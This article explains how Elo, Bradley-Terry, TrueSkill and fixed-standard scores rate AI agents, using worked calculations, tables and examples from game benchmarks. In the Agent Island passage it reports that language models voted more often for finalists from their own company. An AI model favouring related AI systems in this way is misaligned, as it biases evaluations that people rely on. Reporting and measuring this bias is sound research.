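# Relative ratings and fixed standards in evaluating AI agents: Elo, TrueSkill and absolute anchors

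## What Elo, TrueSkill and fixed-standard scores measure

A rating system turns the results of contests into one number for each competitor. Chess federations have ranked their members this way since the 1960s, and online game services use ratings to match players of similar skill. AI researchers use them to rank agents, which are programs that choose their own moves in a game, a negotiation or a conversation. Two widely used systems, Elo and TrueSkill, produce relative ratings. These are calculated entirely from results between agents, and only the differences between them are meaningful. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its pool, the set of agents whose matches went into the calculation.

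An evaluator can instead give an agent a fixed-standard score, which measures it against something that does not change when other agents join or leave. The standard might be a frozen opponent (a program that no longer changes), the best possible move in each position, or the known right answer to a question. Such a score can look similar to a relative rating, but an agent can do well on one without improving on the other.

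### The Elo formula

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, introduced his system in 1959, and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted it in 1970. Many sports award points that accumulate. *Ranking and Matchmaking* (Graepel and Herbrich, 2006) explains that these totals grow with the number of events a player enters and ignore who the opponents were. Elo instead treated rating as a problem of estimating the numbers that best predict who will beat whom.

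In the form now most common, the prediction is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the agent's rating minus its opponent's, and E is the expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With equal ratings E is 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. An expected score of 75% may mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws; the formula does not separate them.

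After each game the system corrects the rating by

R′ = R + K(S − E)

where S is the actual score and K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. Take K = 32 and an agent that leads its opponent by 191 points, so that E = 0.75. A win earns it 32 × 0.25 = 8 points and a loss costs it 24. If it really does win three games in four, the gains and losses roughly cancel and its rating hovers where it is. If it wins more often than that, it climbs until the prediction catches up.

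When both agents have the same K, the points one gains are the points the other loses. The two actual scores in a game add up to 1, and so do the two expected scores, so S − E for one side is the negative of S − E for the other. With different Ks, the sum of their ratings can change. If a newcomer with K = 32 beats an equally rated veteran with K = 16, the newcomer gains 16 points and the veteran loses 8, so the pool's total rating rises by 8 although nobody has become stronger. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) describes the Elo model itself as a two-player constant-sum game, in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. That fits chess better than it fits a negotiation that leaves both sides better off.

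Neither the formula nor the update uses the margin of a win. Graepel and Herbrich defend this as a deliberate choice in both Elo and TrueSkill. A player who is behind near the end may sensibly take a risk that will probably make the defeat heavier, and a rating that counted margins would penalize the attempt. The drawback is that an agent that always wins narrowly gets the same rating as one that always beats the same opponents by wide margins.

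### Bradley-Terry: all the results at once

Elo's update handles games one at a time, so the order of the games leaves a trace. Let two agents start at 1,500 with K = 32 and win one game each. Whichever wins second ends about 3 points ahead, because its win came against an opponent that by then had the higher rating. The Bradley-Terry model removes this oddity by fitting every result together. It gives each agent i a positive strength γ_i and sets

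P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j).

The evaluator then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each agent's total score equals its expected total under the model against the opponents it actually met. The batch method therefore makes the quantity S − E from the Elo update sum to zero over each agent's games, whereas Elo adjusts ratings by one small step after each game. A strength γ converts to Elo points as 400 × log₁₀ γ plus an arbitrary constant.

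The Bradley-Terry model is older than Elo's system. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it at the end of the 1920s, and according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), it is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who independently rediscovered it in 1952. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) treats the Elo and Bradley-Terry models as closely related mathematically, with Elo adding a simple rule for updating ratings. Elo assumed that a player's performance on the day follows a bell curve, but the formula above uses the logistic curve, which makes it match Bradley-Terry.

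In AI, the same mathematics applies even when the "match" is not a game. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators of large language models treat two models' responses to the same prompt as the contestants and a judge's preference as the result.

Suppose agent A scores 75% against B, and B scores 75% against C. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 400 × log₁₀ 3, or about 191 points, so A is rated about 382 points above C. Putting D = 382 into the formula gives A an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.955)), or 90%, against C. Strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for A, B and C give the same result, since 9 / (9 + 1) is 90%. (Elo's bell curve, with his spread of 200 points for each player's form, gives 91%.) The 90% is predicted from the other two pairings, even if A and C have never played each other. Real matches between them may turn out differently,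 most obviously when A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Nothing so far has fixed where the scale begins. Let C have 1,000 points, B 1,191 and A 1,382. Now add 1,000 to all three:

| Agent | Original rating | After adding 1,000 | Expected score against C, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,382 | 2,382 | 90% |
| B | 1,191 | 2,191 | 75% |
| C | 1,000 | 2,000 | (itself) |

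Adding the same number to every Elo rating leaves the differences between ratings unchanged, so expected scores and future updates stay the same too. No set of results, however large, could show that the original list is right and the shifted one wrong. Fang and colleagues state formally that results determine the logarithms of the strengths only up to an added constant. Whoever publishes a list has to pick that constant, and common choices are to make the logarithms sum to zero or to give a chosen agent the value zero. The 400 in the Elo formula is also a convention, which sets how many points correspond to given odds.

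Ratings from separate pools therefore cannot be compared. If one laboratory's best agent is rated 2,400 on its own ladder and another laboratory's is rated 2,100 on a different ladder, the 300-point difference has no meaning until agents from the two pools play each other. A chain of results must connect all the agents before the model can place them on one scale, because every rating in an unconnected group can be shifted by the same amount without changing the model's predictions within that group.

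In self-play, an agent trains or is tested against itself or its earlier versions, so the rating pool may contain no other agents. Suppose C, B and A are successive versions of one program, and A, the newest, is rated 382 points above C, the oldest. That lead is sound evidence that A beats its earlier versions. But A might not do better than they would against unrelated opponents, because it may have learned to exploit a weakness that only versions of this program share.

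### TrueSkill: a mean and an uncertainty

An Elo rating doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent that has played five games and one that has played five hundred can both be rated 1,500. Chess officials traditionally dealt with this by calling a player's rating provisional until the player had completed a fixed number of games, perhaps 20. In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman developed a better solution, the Glicko system, which attaches an uncertainty to each rating. In 2006 Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* adapted the idea for Microsoft's Xbox Live service, where matches often have more than two sides and the sides are often teams.

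TrueSkill represents what is known about a player's skill as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A newcomer starts with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33, so nearly the whole curve lies between 0 and 50. TrueSkill models a player's performance in each game as varying around their skill with a standard deviation β, which Herbrich and colleagues set at half the starting σ, or about 4.17. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. Teams finish in order of performance, and two teams draw if their performances fall within a set margin of each other. After the match, TrueSkill updates the curves from the observed order of finish using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. It then replaces each updated curve with the bell curve that fits it best.

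For two players and no draws, this comes down to a short calculation, which Microsoft Research sets out in its guide to the system. With w for the winner and l for the loser,

c² = 2β² + σ_w² + σ_l²

μ_w′ = μ_w + (σ_w² / c) × v

μ_l′ = μ_l − (σ_l² / c) × v

The factor v measures how surprising the result is. It is about 0.80 when the two means are equal, larger when the underdog wins, and close to zero when a strong favourite wins. The update also reduces both standard deviations, the larger one by more.

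When two newcomers play, c is 13.2, so the winner's mean rises from 25 to 29.2, the loser's falls from 25 to 20.8, and σ falls to about 7.2 for both. The changes in the mean are equal and opposite, as in Elo. If a newcomer instead beats a veteran with a mean of 25 and a σ of 2, the newcomer gains 5.3 points and the veteran loses 0.3. The same factor v applies to both players, but each player's update multiplies it by that player's own variance, and the newcomer's variance is 17 times as large. TrueSkill's updates to the mean therefore cancel only when the two uncertainties are equal. This is intended, because the match gives a lot of information about the newcomer and hardly any about the veteran.

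The same principle applies with more players, as in Microsoft Research's example of a match between eight newcomers. The player in first place rises to a mean of 36.8 and the player in last place falls to 13.2. Because all eight began with the same σ, the top four gain exactly as much in total as the bottom four lose. Afterwards the players in the middle have the smallest uncertainty, about 4.9 compared with 5.7 for the winner, because their wins and losses bound their skill estimates from both sides, while the winner has only wins.

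Leaderboards usually show a cautious figure, μ − 3σ, which the player's skill exceeds with a probability of about 99% if the model is right. A newcomer therefore starts at 25 − 3 × 8.33 = 0. Subtracting 3σ can reverse the order of two players. A player with a mean of 30 and a σ of 5 is shown at 15, below a player with a mean of 28 and a σ of 2, who is shown at 22, even though the first is more likely to win a game between them. A player can even win a race and drop in the table, as Microsoft Research explains. The system widens σ slightly before every match in case the player's skill has changed, and a win over three much weaker opponents provides too little information to narrow it again. A reader who sees only the displayed figure cannot tell a weak agent from a strong one that has played few games.

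Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill against Elo on thousands of results from a trial version of the game *Halo 2*, counting how often each system ranked the two sides in the wrong order before a game. Across all games the two were close. TrueSkill erred in 32.4% of one-against-one games and Elo in 33.2%, while Elo was very slightly ahead with small teams. The researchers also had each system pick the games it thought most even and give them to the other to predict. The gap in one-against-one games was then much wider, with Elo erring 40.6% of the time and TrueSkill 30.8%, though the two figures come from different sets of games. TrueSkill's clearer advantage was that its ratings settled after far fewer games. These comparisons all tested how well ratings predict further games among the same population of players, and a system could predict those perfectly while the whole population got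 steadily worse.

The starting mean of 25 also does not tie the scale to anything outside the pool. Herbrich and colleagues noticed on Xbox Live that the whole distribution of skills sank below its starting point when newcomers kept losing their first few games. This probably happened because, as in the arithmetic above, an uncertain loser drops several points while an established winner gains a fraction of one, so the average falls. Tighter matchmaking after a reset removed the effect. The level of play represented by a mean of 25 therefore changed over time, depending on who had joined and whom they played.

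AI competitions have adopted TrueSkill with its original settings. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2025 conference in which 76 teams submitted 944 language-model agents to play four games for two to six players, ranging from a troop-allocation duel to a game of hidden killers and villagers. Every agent started with a rating of 25 and a standard deviation of 25/3. After an open first stage, the organisers froze the submissions, reset all the ratings and ran a final. An agent rated 30 in the open stage and an agent rated 30 in the final were rated against different pools of opponents, so their equal ratings are not evidence that they were equally strong.

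### Relative, anchored and fixed

Evaluators who want a steadier scale often choose a reference agent, called the anchor, and fix its rating permanently, for example at 1,000 points. The other agents' ratings are then anchored ratings. Fixing the anchor's rating removes the free constant, and if the anchor agent itself is also frozen, the ratings can show improvement across the rest of the pool. Suppose that every other agent improves by the same amount. Their results against each other stay the same, so a purely relative list shows no change. But their results against the frozen agent improve, and because its rating is held at 1,000, their ratings all rise.

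Even when one agent's rating is fixed as an anchor, the other ratings still depend on which agents are in the pool. In a pool of two agents, A scores 75% against a frozen agent C. With C anchored at 1,000, A is rated 1,191. B then joins, and each pair plays the same number of games. A scores 55% against B, B scores 85% against C, and A still scores 75% against C. No set of Bradley-Terry ratings reproduces all three results. The best fit puts A and B level at 1,241, so the model predicts that each will score 80% against C and 50% against the other. These predictions match each agent's total score (130 points per 200 games for A and for B, and 40 for C), but not the result of any pairing.

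| Measure of A | Pool of A and C | After B joins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative rating (pool average set to 1,000) | 1,095 | 1,080 |
| Anchored rating (C set to 1,000) | 1,191 | 1,241 |
| Fixed-standard score (A's result against frozen C) | 75% | 75% |

Neither A nor C has changed, but one of A's ratings fell by 15 points and the other rose by 50. The score against the frozen opponent stayed the same. The ratings also depend on how many games each pair plays. If the evaluator had played very few games between A and C and a great many in the other two pairings, the fit would have relied mainly on the results against B and placed A near 1,336, with C still at exactly 1,000.

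A would have stayed at 1,191 if B had scored 75% against C and 50% against A, because the three results would have been consistent with each other. An anchored rating is stable to the extent that the agents' results fit the model, and an anchor cannot guarantee that they will. Ratings also move by chance, because real percentages come from a limited number of games. Some ways of choosing anchors are better than others, and several anchors can be used together, but any rating that uses matches between the tested agents will depend somewhat on which agents those were.

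Marris and colleagues describe a plain average score against everyone in the pool as the simplest rating procedure, but object that it, too, depends heavily on which strategies are in the pool. Adding an agent that is easy to beat can raise another agent's average. Elo and Bradley-Terry at least account for opponents' strength, as far as one number per agent can express it.

The average becomes a fixed-standard score when every agent faces the same opponents on the same schedule. *MINDGAMES* provides a frozen pool of highly ranked agents from the final that rarely made illegal moves, along with a set tournament schedule. A developer can run a new agent against this pool privately, and if each new agent is tested separately, its results don't depend on the other new agents. Other fixed standards need no opponent. A strong backgammon program can analyse a finished game and calculate how much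 of the expected winnings a player lost per decision, on average. A test with known answers can be scored by counting the correct ones.

A's 75% score against C may not predict how A would do against opponents who play differently from C. Once an agent wins every game against C, its score also can't show further improvement, because even a much stronger later version would still score 100%. A live pool avoids this ceiling because new and stronger opponents keep joining, which is a good part of why evaluators accept a scale that moves.

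## Choosing a score that supports the claim

The choice between a relative rating and a fixed-standard score depends on the claim the score is meant to support. "Our agent is the best" might mean that it leads a table, that it beats a particular rival, that it improves on last year's version, or that it plays as well as a professional. These claims need different data, and some of them can't be established by playing more games within one pool.

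### Claims about agents in one pool

The most modest claim is that agent A is ahead of agent B in a given pool. A relative rating can support this claim if a chain of results connects the two agents and they have played enough games to tell them apart. For example, *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rates 39 language models from 147,015 matches in ten games on Game Arena, a platform where Kaggle and Google DeepMind have models play against each other. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 424 points (95% confidence interval 416 to 432) and Gemini 4 Argon second with 361 (354 to 368). The intervals don't overlap, which supports the claim that Carbon is ahead of Argon in that pool. The paper notes that all its ratings depend on the models and games included.

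The claim that A will beat B at a given rate is stronger. Carbon's 63-point lead converts to an expected score of 59%, but the conversion assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes this pairing. The direct evidence is games between A and B under the conditions the claim is about. In an earlier release of the same leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 had 247.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol had 243.3, which predicts a score of about 49% for Sol. Sol won 59% of their poker matches (118 wins and 82 losses), while Opus 5 beat Sol overall in every board game except chess. The nearly equal ratings were reasonable as an average over ten games, but they predicted the results in several of those games poorly.

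Scores against a fixed opponent have the same problem. If A and B have each played only a frozen agent C, any estimate of how often A would beat B is still a prediction.

Claims about progress over time cause more trouble, because readers compare new ratings with old ones. GPT-5.5 led the first release of the ten-game leaderboard with 310.6 points and came fifth in the next with 283.6. Plomecka and colleagues had tried to keep the scale steady by fixing the average rating of the models that had not changed. But 16 models had joined in the meantime, and the researchers had retested eight of the original 23 with updated software for presenting the games, so the drop of 27 points is not evidence that GPT-5.5 had become weaker. Human chess has the same difficulty. The average rating of the ten best active players rose from 2,751 in July 2000 to 2,794 in July 2014, but we can't tell from results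 between contemporaries how much of that rise came from better play. Elo thought it futile to compare players of different eras by their ratings.

To show that this year's agent is stronger than last year's, an evaluator can keep a frozen copy of last year's agent and have the new agent play it, or give both agents the same test. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* infers a large improvement from the Gemini 2.5 models to the Gemini 3 models from the chess leaderboard. That inference is sound if both generations have ratings from one connected set of matches, since the older models then act as frozen opponents. But Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) warn in the platform's technical report, *Game Arena*, that the network of matches can split into unconnected groups as companies withdraw their older models.

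### Two pools with identical ratings

Suppose one laboratory runs a pool of two agents, W and X, and another runs a pool of two others, Y and Z. X scores 75% against W, and Z scores 75% against Y. Each laboratory sets its weaker agent to 0, so both publish the same ratings, 0 and 191.

In fact Y and Z are far stronger than W and X. On a common Bradley-Terry scale, the strengths are 1 for W, 3 for X, 27 for Y and 81 for Z. The second laboratory could play a million more games between Y and Z without discovering this, because the model's prediction for the pair depends only on the ratio of 81 to 27, which equals the ratio of 3 to 1 in the first pool. The published results are equally probable whether the second pool is 573 points stronger, equally strong or 573 points weaker. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, writes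 that with no comparisons between two sets, there is "no basis for ranking" the members of one against the other.

Now suppose X plays 20 games against Y and wins two. Odds of 9 to 1 in Y's favor correspond to a rating 382 points above X's, and a single fit to all the results places the four agents on one scale.

| Agent | Pool | Rating in its own pool | Rating on the common scale |
|---|---|---|---|
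| W | First | 0 | 0 |
| X | First | 191 | 191 |
| Y | Second | 0 | 573 |
| Z | Second | 191 | 764 |

A reader comparing the two published lists directly would expect Z to score 75% against W, but Z's expected score on the common scale is about 99%.

Twenty games are enough to show which pool is stronger, but not by how much. If X wins two of 20 games, a 95% confidence interval for its true win rate runs from about 1% to 32%, so Y's lead could be from about 130 to 760 points. With 20 wins in 200 games, the range narrows to roughly 300 to 470. Spreading the games over several pairings is also safer, in case Y's style happens to work well against X.

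The weaker pool must also win at least one game against the stronger one. If X had lost all 20 games, the estimated gap would have grown without limit, because each increase makes the observed results slightly more probable. More generally, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that the fit fails if some group of competitors has never played the rest, or has played them and never won. An evaluator who expects a large gap should therefore start by matching the best of the weaker pool against the worst of the stronger, as in this example.

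Agents that play in both pools can provide the link instead, and so can an unchanged test that both laboratories use.

### Claims about a stated level

An agent can rank first in its pool and still fall far short of an outside standard. OpenAI's o3 won the first Game Arena chess exhibition in August 2025. Chessdom, a chess news site, reported estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, Grok. A rating of 1686 is typical of a club player, while the grandmaster title requires 2500.

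To show that an agent has reached a human professional's level, evaluators need results against professionals or against opponents already rated on the same scale as professionals. *LLM CHESS* (2025) describes the second approach, in which language models play a chess engine at several settings with known Elo ratings, and the evaluator finds the rating at which a model's expected total score equals its actual total. On this scale, a player that chose its moves at random was rated −122.3 after 1,000 games against each of four engine settings. Readers can compare low-rated models with this random player, a comparison that choosing a zero point would not provide.

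Perfect play is a usable standard only in games where someone has worked it out. According to Plomecka and colleagues, this holds for two of their ten games. Checkers is a draw with best play, and in Four in a Row the player who moves first can force a win. An agent that loses a game of checkers has therefore made a mistake, whoever its opponent was. Nobody has completely solved chess or no-limit poker, so evaluators have to approximate perfect play with a strong program.

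A score that indicates a certain level of skill in people may not indicate the same level in a program. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) uses puzzles from the chess server Lichess, which rates them by how human players fare. These ratings are relative and keep changing, so the benchmark freezes them to get a fixed scale of difficulty. But a puzzle that is hard for people may not be equally hard for a language model, so a model that solves half the puzzles rated 1,980 has not been shown to play like a person rated 1,980.

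| Claim | Data that identify it | Score that can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| A is ahead of B in this pool | Enough results to connect A and B and separate them | Relative rating |
| A will beat B at a given rate | Games between A and B under the conditions of the claim | Their head-to-head score, or a rating difference if the model fits this pairing |
| This year's agent is stronger than last year's | Games against a frozen copy of last year's agent, or the same unchanged test for both | Head-to-head score, rating from one connected set of matches, or fixed-standard score |
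| An agent from one pool is stronger than an agent from another | Games between the pools with wins on both sides, shared agents, or the same unchanged test | Ratings from a single fit to all results, or fixed-standard score |
| An agent has reached a stated level | Results against opponents at that level, or a known best move or right answer | Fixed-standard score, or a rating anchored to opponents at that level |

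### The case for relative ratings

Although fixed standards can support more of these claims, there are reasons to build a benchmark out of opponents. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Game Arena in August 2025, gives the main ones. Models trained on internet text may remember the answers to a published test, and as scores approach 100%, the test stops separating the best models. Human judges can compare models on fresh questions, but their preferences are subjective. In a game, the rules determine the winner, and the difficulty rises with the opponent's ability. The Chess.com article *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling Game Arena an "evergreen benchmark" that would get harder as models improved.

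Rating agents against each other in a pool also works where there is no answer key. One of Game Arena's first games was Werewolf, in which eight players talk and vote to expel the two who are secretly werewolves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues consider it computationally intractable to compute the game's exact equilibrium, so nobody can score a speech or a vote against the best possible one. But each game has a winning side, and ratings can be based on those results.

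Opponents can adapt as well. In Game Arena's poker matches, a model sees the history of up to 100 hands, including the other player's private cards, and can change its play to exploit the habits it notices. Developers can also tune an agent to the weaknesses of one frozen opponent, whereas a live pool keeps producing agents with different weaknesses. *JudgeArena* (2026), a framework in which language models judge each other's answers, estimates Elo ratings from battles among many models because results against a single fixed baseline may not be transitive and judges may prefer answers from their own model.

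*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) makes the most direct version of the argument, using a benchmark built around a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven randomly chosen language models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds they talk in private, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose a winner from the two who remain, and only the winner gets credit. Murphy argues that the benchmark is unlikely to saturate because a new model can always outperform the current leader. It should also resist contamination, the leaking of test material into training data, because the other players adapt and there is no fixed set of tasks to memorise.

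Murphy ranks the models with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to contests with more than two players. Each model i has a skill λ_i, and

P(i wins) = λ_i / (sum of the skills of all seven players).

Over 999 games among 49 models, GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64 (95% credible interval 3.73 to 7.97), followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%, compared with the 14% expected if all seven players in a game were equal. Its lead over GPT-5.2 is equivalent to about 104 Elo points, which means it would win about 64% of contests between the two.

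### Whether a pool of opponents resists saturation

Agent Island gives good evidence that GPT-5.5 wins this game more often than the other models do, but it doesn't measure how persuasive GPT-5.5 is. The skills are relative, like Elo ratings, and their scale comes only from Murphy's starting assumption that a typical model has a skill of 1. The raw win rate also depends on the opponents. The statistical model predicts that GPT-5.5 would win 48% of its games against six opponents with a skill of 1, and 14% against six as skilled as itself.

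The claim to resist saturation is therefore right in the narrow sense that a pool can keep separating agents for as long as they differ. Murphy concedes that it could still saturate if new models levelled off, since the leaders would then trade wins. Nobody could tell from the ratings whether those leaders had reached the best possible play or had all stalled at the same mediocre level. The rating difference is zero between two perfect checkers players, who draw every game, and also between two equally matched beginners, who win about equally often. Nor can a new agent always outperform the leader, because nothing can beat a perfect checkers player. Today's language models still have plenty of room to improve at chess, and Google conceded at the launch that specialised engines would beat every frontier model "without a doubt".

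Murphy's data also give a reason to doubt the ranking itself. In final votes between players from different companies, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). For OpenAI finalists, the estimate was 15.7 points. Plackett-Luce assumes that a player's skill does not depend on who else is playing, and Murphy acknowledges that the voting pattern casts doubt on this assumption. Adding more OpenAI models to the pool might raise the rating of an OpenAI model that had not changed. The bias hardly explains GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since both are OpenAI models, but it could have widened their lead over models from other companies.

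### The case for fixed standards

A fixed-standard score keeps its meaning when other agents enter or leave the comparison. If an agent scores 40% in 2026 against a stored version of a chess engine, at a set skill level and time limit, then an agent that scores 60% under the same conditions in 2030 has done better, even if nobody can run the older agent any more. Being able to compare agents without rerunning the older one matters with commercial language models. Game Arena, for example, retired six of its models in early October 2026 as newer ones arrived.

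Fixed standards are also cheaper to maintain. Adding 16 new models to Game Arena took 81,636 matches and about $639,000 in model fees, even though Plomecka and colleagues used a scheduler that ran fewer matches between models whose order was already clear. A new agent has to play many of the pool's existing members, so it needs more matches as the pool grows. With a fixed panel of opponents, the number of games each new agent needs doesn't rise as more agents are added.

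A fixed standard covers only a limited range, and a relative rating can do better at the edges of that range. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rated 24 chess engines in two ways, from games among themselves and from games against reference engines of known strength. For the 12 engines within range of the references, the two sets of ratings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.94. Games against the references could not separate engines below about 1,500 points, so the other 12 were all rated at the floor, but games among the engines could still rank them.

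An evaluator can report both a relative rating and a score against a fixed standard. For chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set the rating of the lowest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to 0, which put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1,325. They also matched the models against the chess engine Stockfish at several skill levels to estimate their strength outside the pool. They warn that these estimates are less reliable beyond the range of those levels. The 1,325 points support a claim about Gemini's lead over DeepSeek, but a claim about how well Gemini plays chess has to rest on the games against Stockfish.

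## Playing the matches and fitting the ratings

Even within a single pool, whether one agent ranks above another depends on how the evaluator arranged the matches and turned the results into ratings.

### Who plays whom

The simplest schedule is a round robin, in which every agent plays every other agent the same number of times. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the pool's size, so 10 agents make 45 pairs and 39 make 741. Evaluators with large pools therefore tend to play some pairs less than others. One way to do this is matchmaking, which pairs agents with similar ratings. Plomecka and colleagues instead used an adaptive scheduler that favours pairs whose order is still in doubt, and it played fewer than half the matches of a uniform schedule.

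When results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the ratings depend on how often each pair plays, as in the earlier example of A, B and C. Playing more games on the same schedule doesn't remove this dependence. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) gives an example with five players. Player 2 wins 60% of its games against player 3 and does at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But the schedule contains only four pairings: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 5 against 3.

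Player 3 meets only player 5 and beats it 99% of the time. Odds of 99 to 1 put player 3 about 798 points above player 5. Player 2's link to player 5 runs through player 4. It beats player 4 70% of the time, which is worth 147 points, and player 4 beats player 5 51% of the time, which is worth 7. Player 2 therefore ends up only 154 points above player 5. A round robin with the same win rates gives a different order:

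| Player | Average score against the other four | Rating from the four pairings | Rating from a round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 950 | 1,070 |
| 2 | 57.5% | 150 | 390 |
| 3 | 50% | 800 | 320 |
| 4 | 30.5% | 10 | 160 |
| 5 | 13% | 0 | 0 |

(Ratings are rounded to the nearest 10, with player 5 set to 0.)

The four-pairing ratings predict that player 3 will beat player 2 about 98% of the time, but it actually wins 40%. Confidence intervals don't reveal this error. Tang and colleagues simulated 10,000 games on this schedule and resampled them 100 times. The resulting 90% intervals ran from about 125 to 203 points for player 2 and from 726 to 813 for player 3. These intervals show how much the ratings would vary if the same schedule were repeated, but not what the ratings would be under a different schedule.

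A chain of results connects all five players, but that alone doesn't make their ratings trustworthy. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, proved that a fixed, connected schedule leads to exactly one final set of ratings, but that if the true win rates don't fit a single scale, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

Real results often don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Tang and colleagues tested it on eight datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and votes on language models' answers, and rejected it in all eight. Yet in six of them, Elo and its close relatives predicted the next game better than more flexible methods did. Tang and colleagues attribute this to most players having too few games for the flexible methods to learn from. Those methods did better on the card game Hearthstone, where 27 types of deck averaged more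 than 4,600 games each. A pool of a few dozen AI agents with thousands of games each is closer to the Hearthstone case. Good predictions are also weaker evidence for the ratings than they seem, because they concern the games that the matchmaker chose. Ratings could predict those games well and still misplace agents that seldom meet.

One remedy is to make every pair count equally, however often it played. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) takes the logarithm of the odds for each pair and finds the ratings whose differences come closest to these values. In the five-player example, this puts player 2 about 44 points ahead of player 3. However, the method needs an estimated win rate for every pair, including pairs that have never met. An evaluator can compromise by giving every pair a minimum number of games, scheduling the rest adaptively, and checking whether equal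 weights change the order.

### Seats and seeds

In many games it matters who moves first or where each player starts. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) measured this by running 10,000 games of UNO between agents of the same type, and the opening player won most often. If the first player won 60% of games between equally strong agents, an agent that always went first would appear 70 points stronger than its equal. Playing more games wouldn't remove this error. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) reports 35,000 games in which the lower-level model always had the same seat, and acknowledges that the differences it found cannot be separated from the effect of the seat.

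The usual solution is to play each game twice with the seats exchanged. In *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), nine systems played a round robin of 7,200 games arranged in pairs. Both games in a pair used the same map and random seed, which determines the chance events, but the teams swapped starting positions. With three players, every agent needs a turn in every seat. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) balanced its 480 main matches so that each participant took each seat four times in each of ten games.

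Repeated games add information only if they can turn out differently. Five of the nine systems in *MARL-BattleGrounds* choose their actions deterministically, and games between two such systems don't depend on the seed. If the two systems play the same map from the same positions, they will produce the same game. Counting it ten times would make a rating look more certain than it is. The two games of a swapped pair aren't fully independent either, so resampling whole pairs is safer when estimating uncertainty.

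### How many games are enough

If A wins a share p of its games against B, the estimated rating difference is

D = 173.7 × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. After n independent games without draws, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small error in p changes D by 173.7 / (p(1 − p)) times as much, so

standard error of D ≈ 173.7 / √(n p(1 − p)).

For even opponents, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so the standard error of the rating difference is 173.7 / 5, or about 35 points, after 100 games and about 11 points after 1,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, or about 68 points after 100 games. If two agents are really 20 points apart, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time after about 1,200 games.

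Lopsided pairings are less informative. At p = 0.9, the standard error after 100 games is 58 points, so matching agents of similar strength is statistically better. Draws reduce the error. If evenly matched opponents draw half their games, the standard error after 100 games is about 25 points.

When two agents are linked only through others, the errors along the chain accumulate. With four links of 100 even games each, the standard error of the rating difference between the agents at the two ends is about 69 points. In a round robin of ten equal agents with 100 games per pair, it is about 16 points for any two agents, because each pair can also be compared through the other eight. This improvement depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right.

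### Online updates and batch fits

Elo's online (game-by-game) updates are most sensitive to K and to the order of the games when two agents are nearly equal. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models of fixed strength, then reshuffled the same results and tried values of K from 1 to 64. When the true win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering could rank the weaker model first, and high values of K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much steadier. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that some models' ranks could remain unstable even after many reshuffles. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) ran its 20-player round robin three times in random order and averaged the Elo scores, which can remove only part of the effect of game order.

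An online rating also keeps fluctuating, even if the agent never changes. Suppose an agent plays opponents whose ratings are fixed and correct. Each game adds random variation with variance K² p(1 − p), and the update corrects a fraction K p(1 − p)/173.7 of any error. These effects balance when the rating's standard deviation is about √(87K), which is 29 points at K = 10 and 53 points at K = 32. Playing more games doesn't reduce this figure, because new results keep displacing old ones.

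A batch fit has no K, gives the same ratings whatever the order of the games, and has less random error as games accumulate, so it is the natural choice for frozen agents. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which fits a Bradley-Terry model to the stored wins and losses with one reference fixed at zero, then resamples the results and refits 200 times to estimate the uncertainty. The refits include a small penalty on large ratings to keep an agent's rating finite if it wins every resampled game. But a batch fit treats each player's strength as constant, so on a ladder where people are learning, it would average away changes that an online rating can follow.

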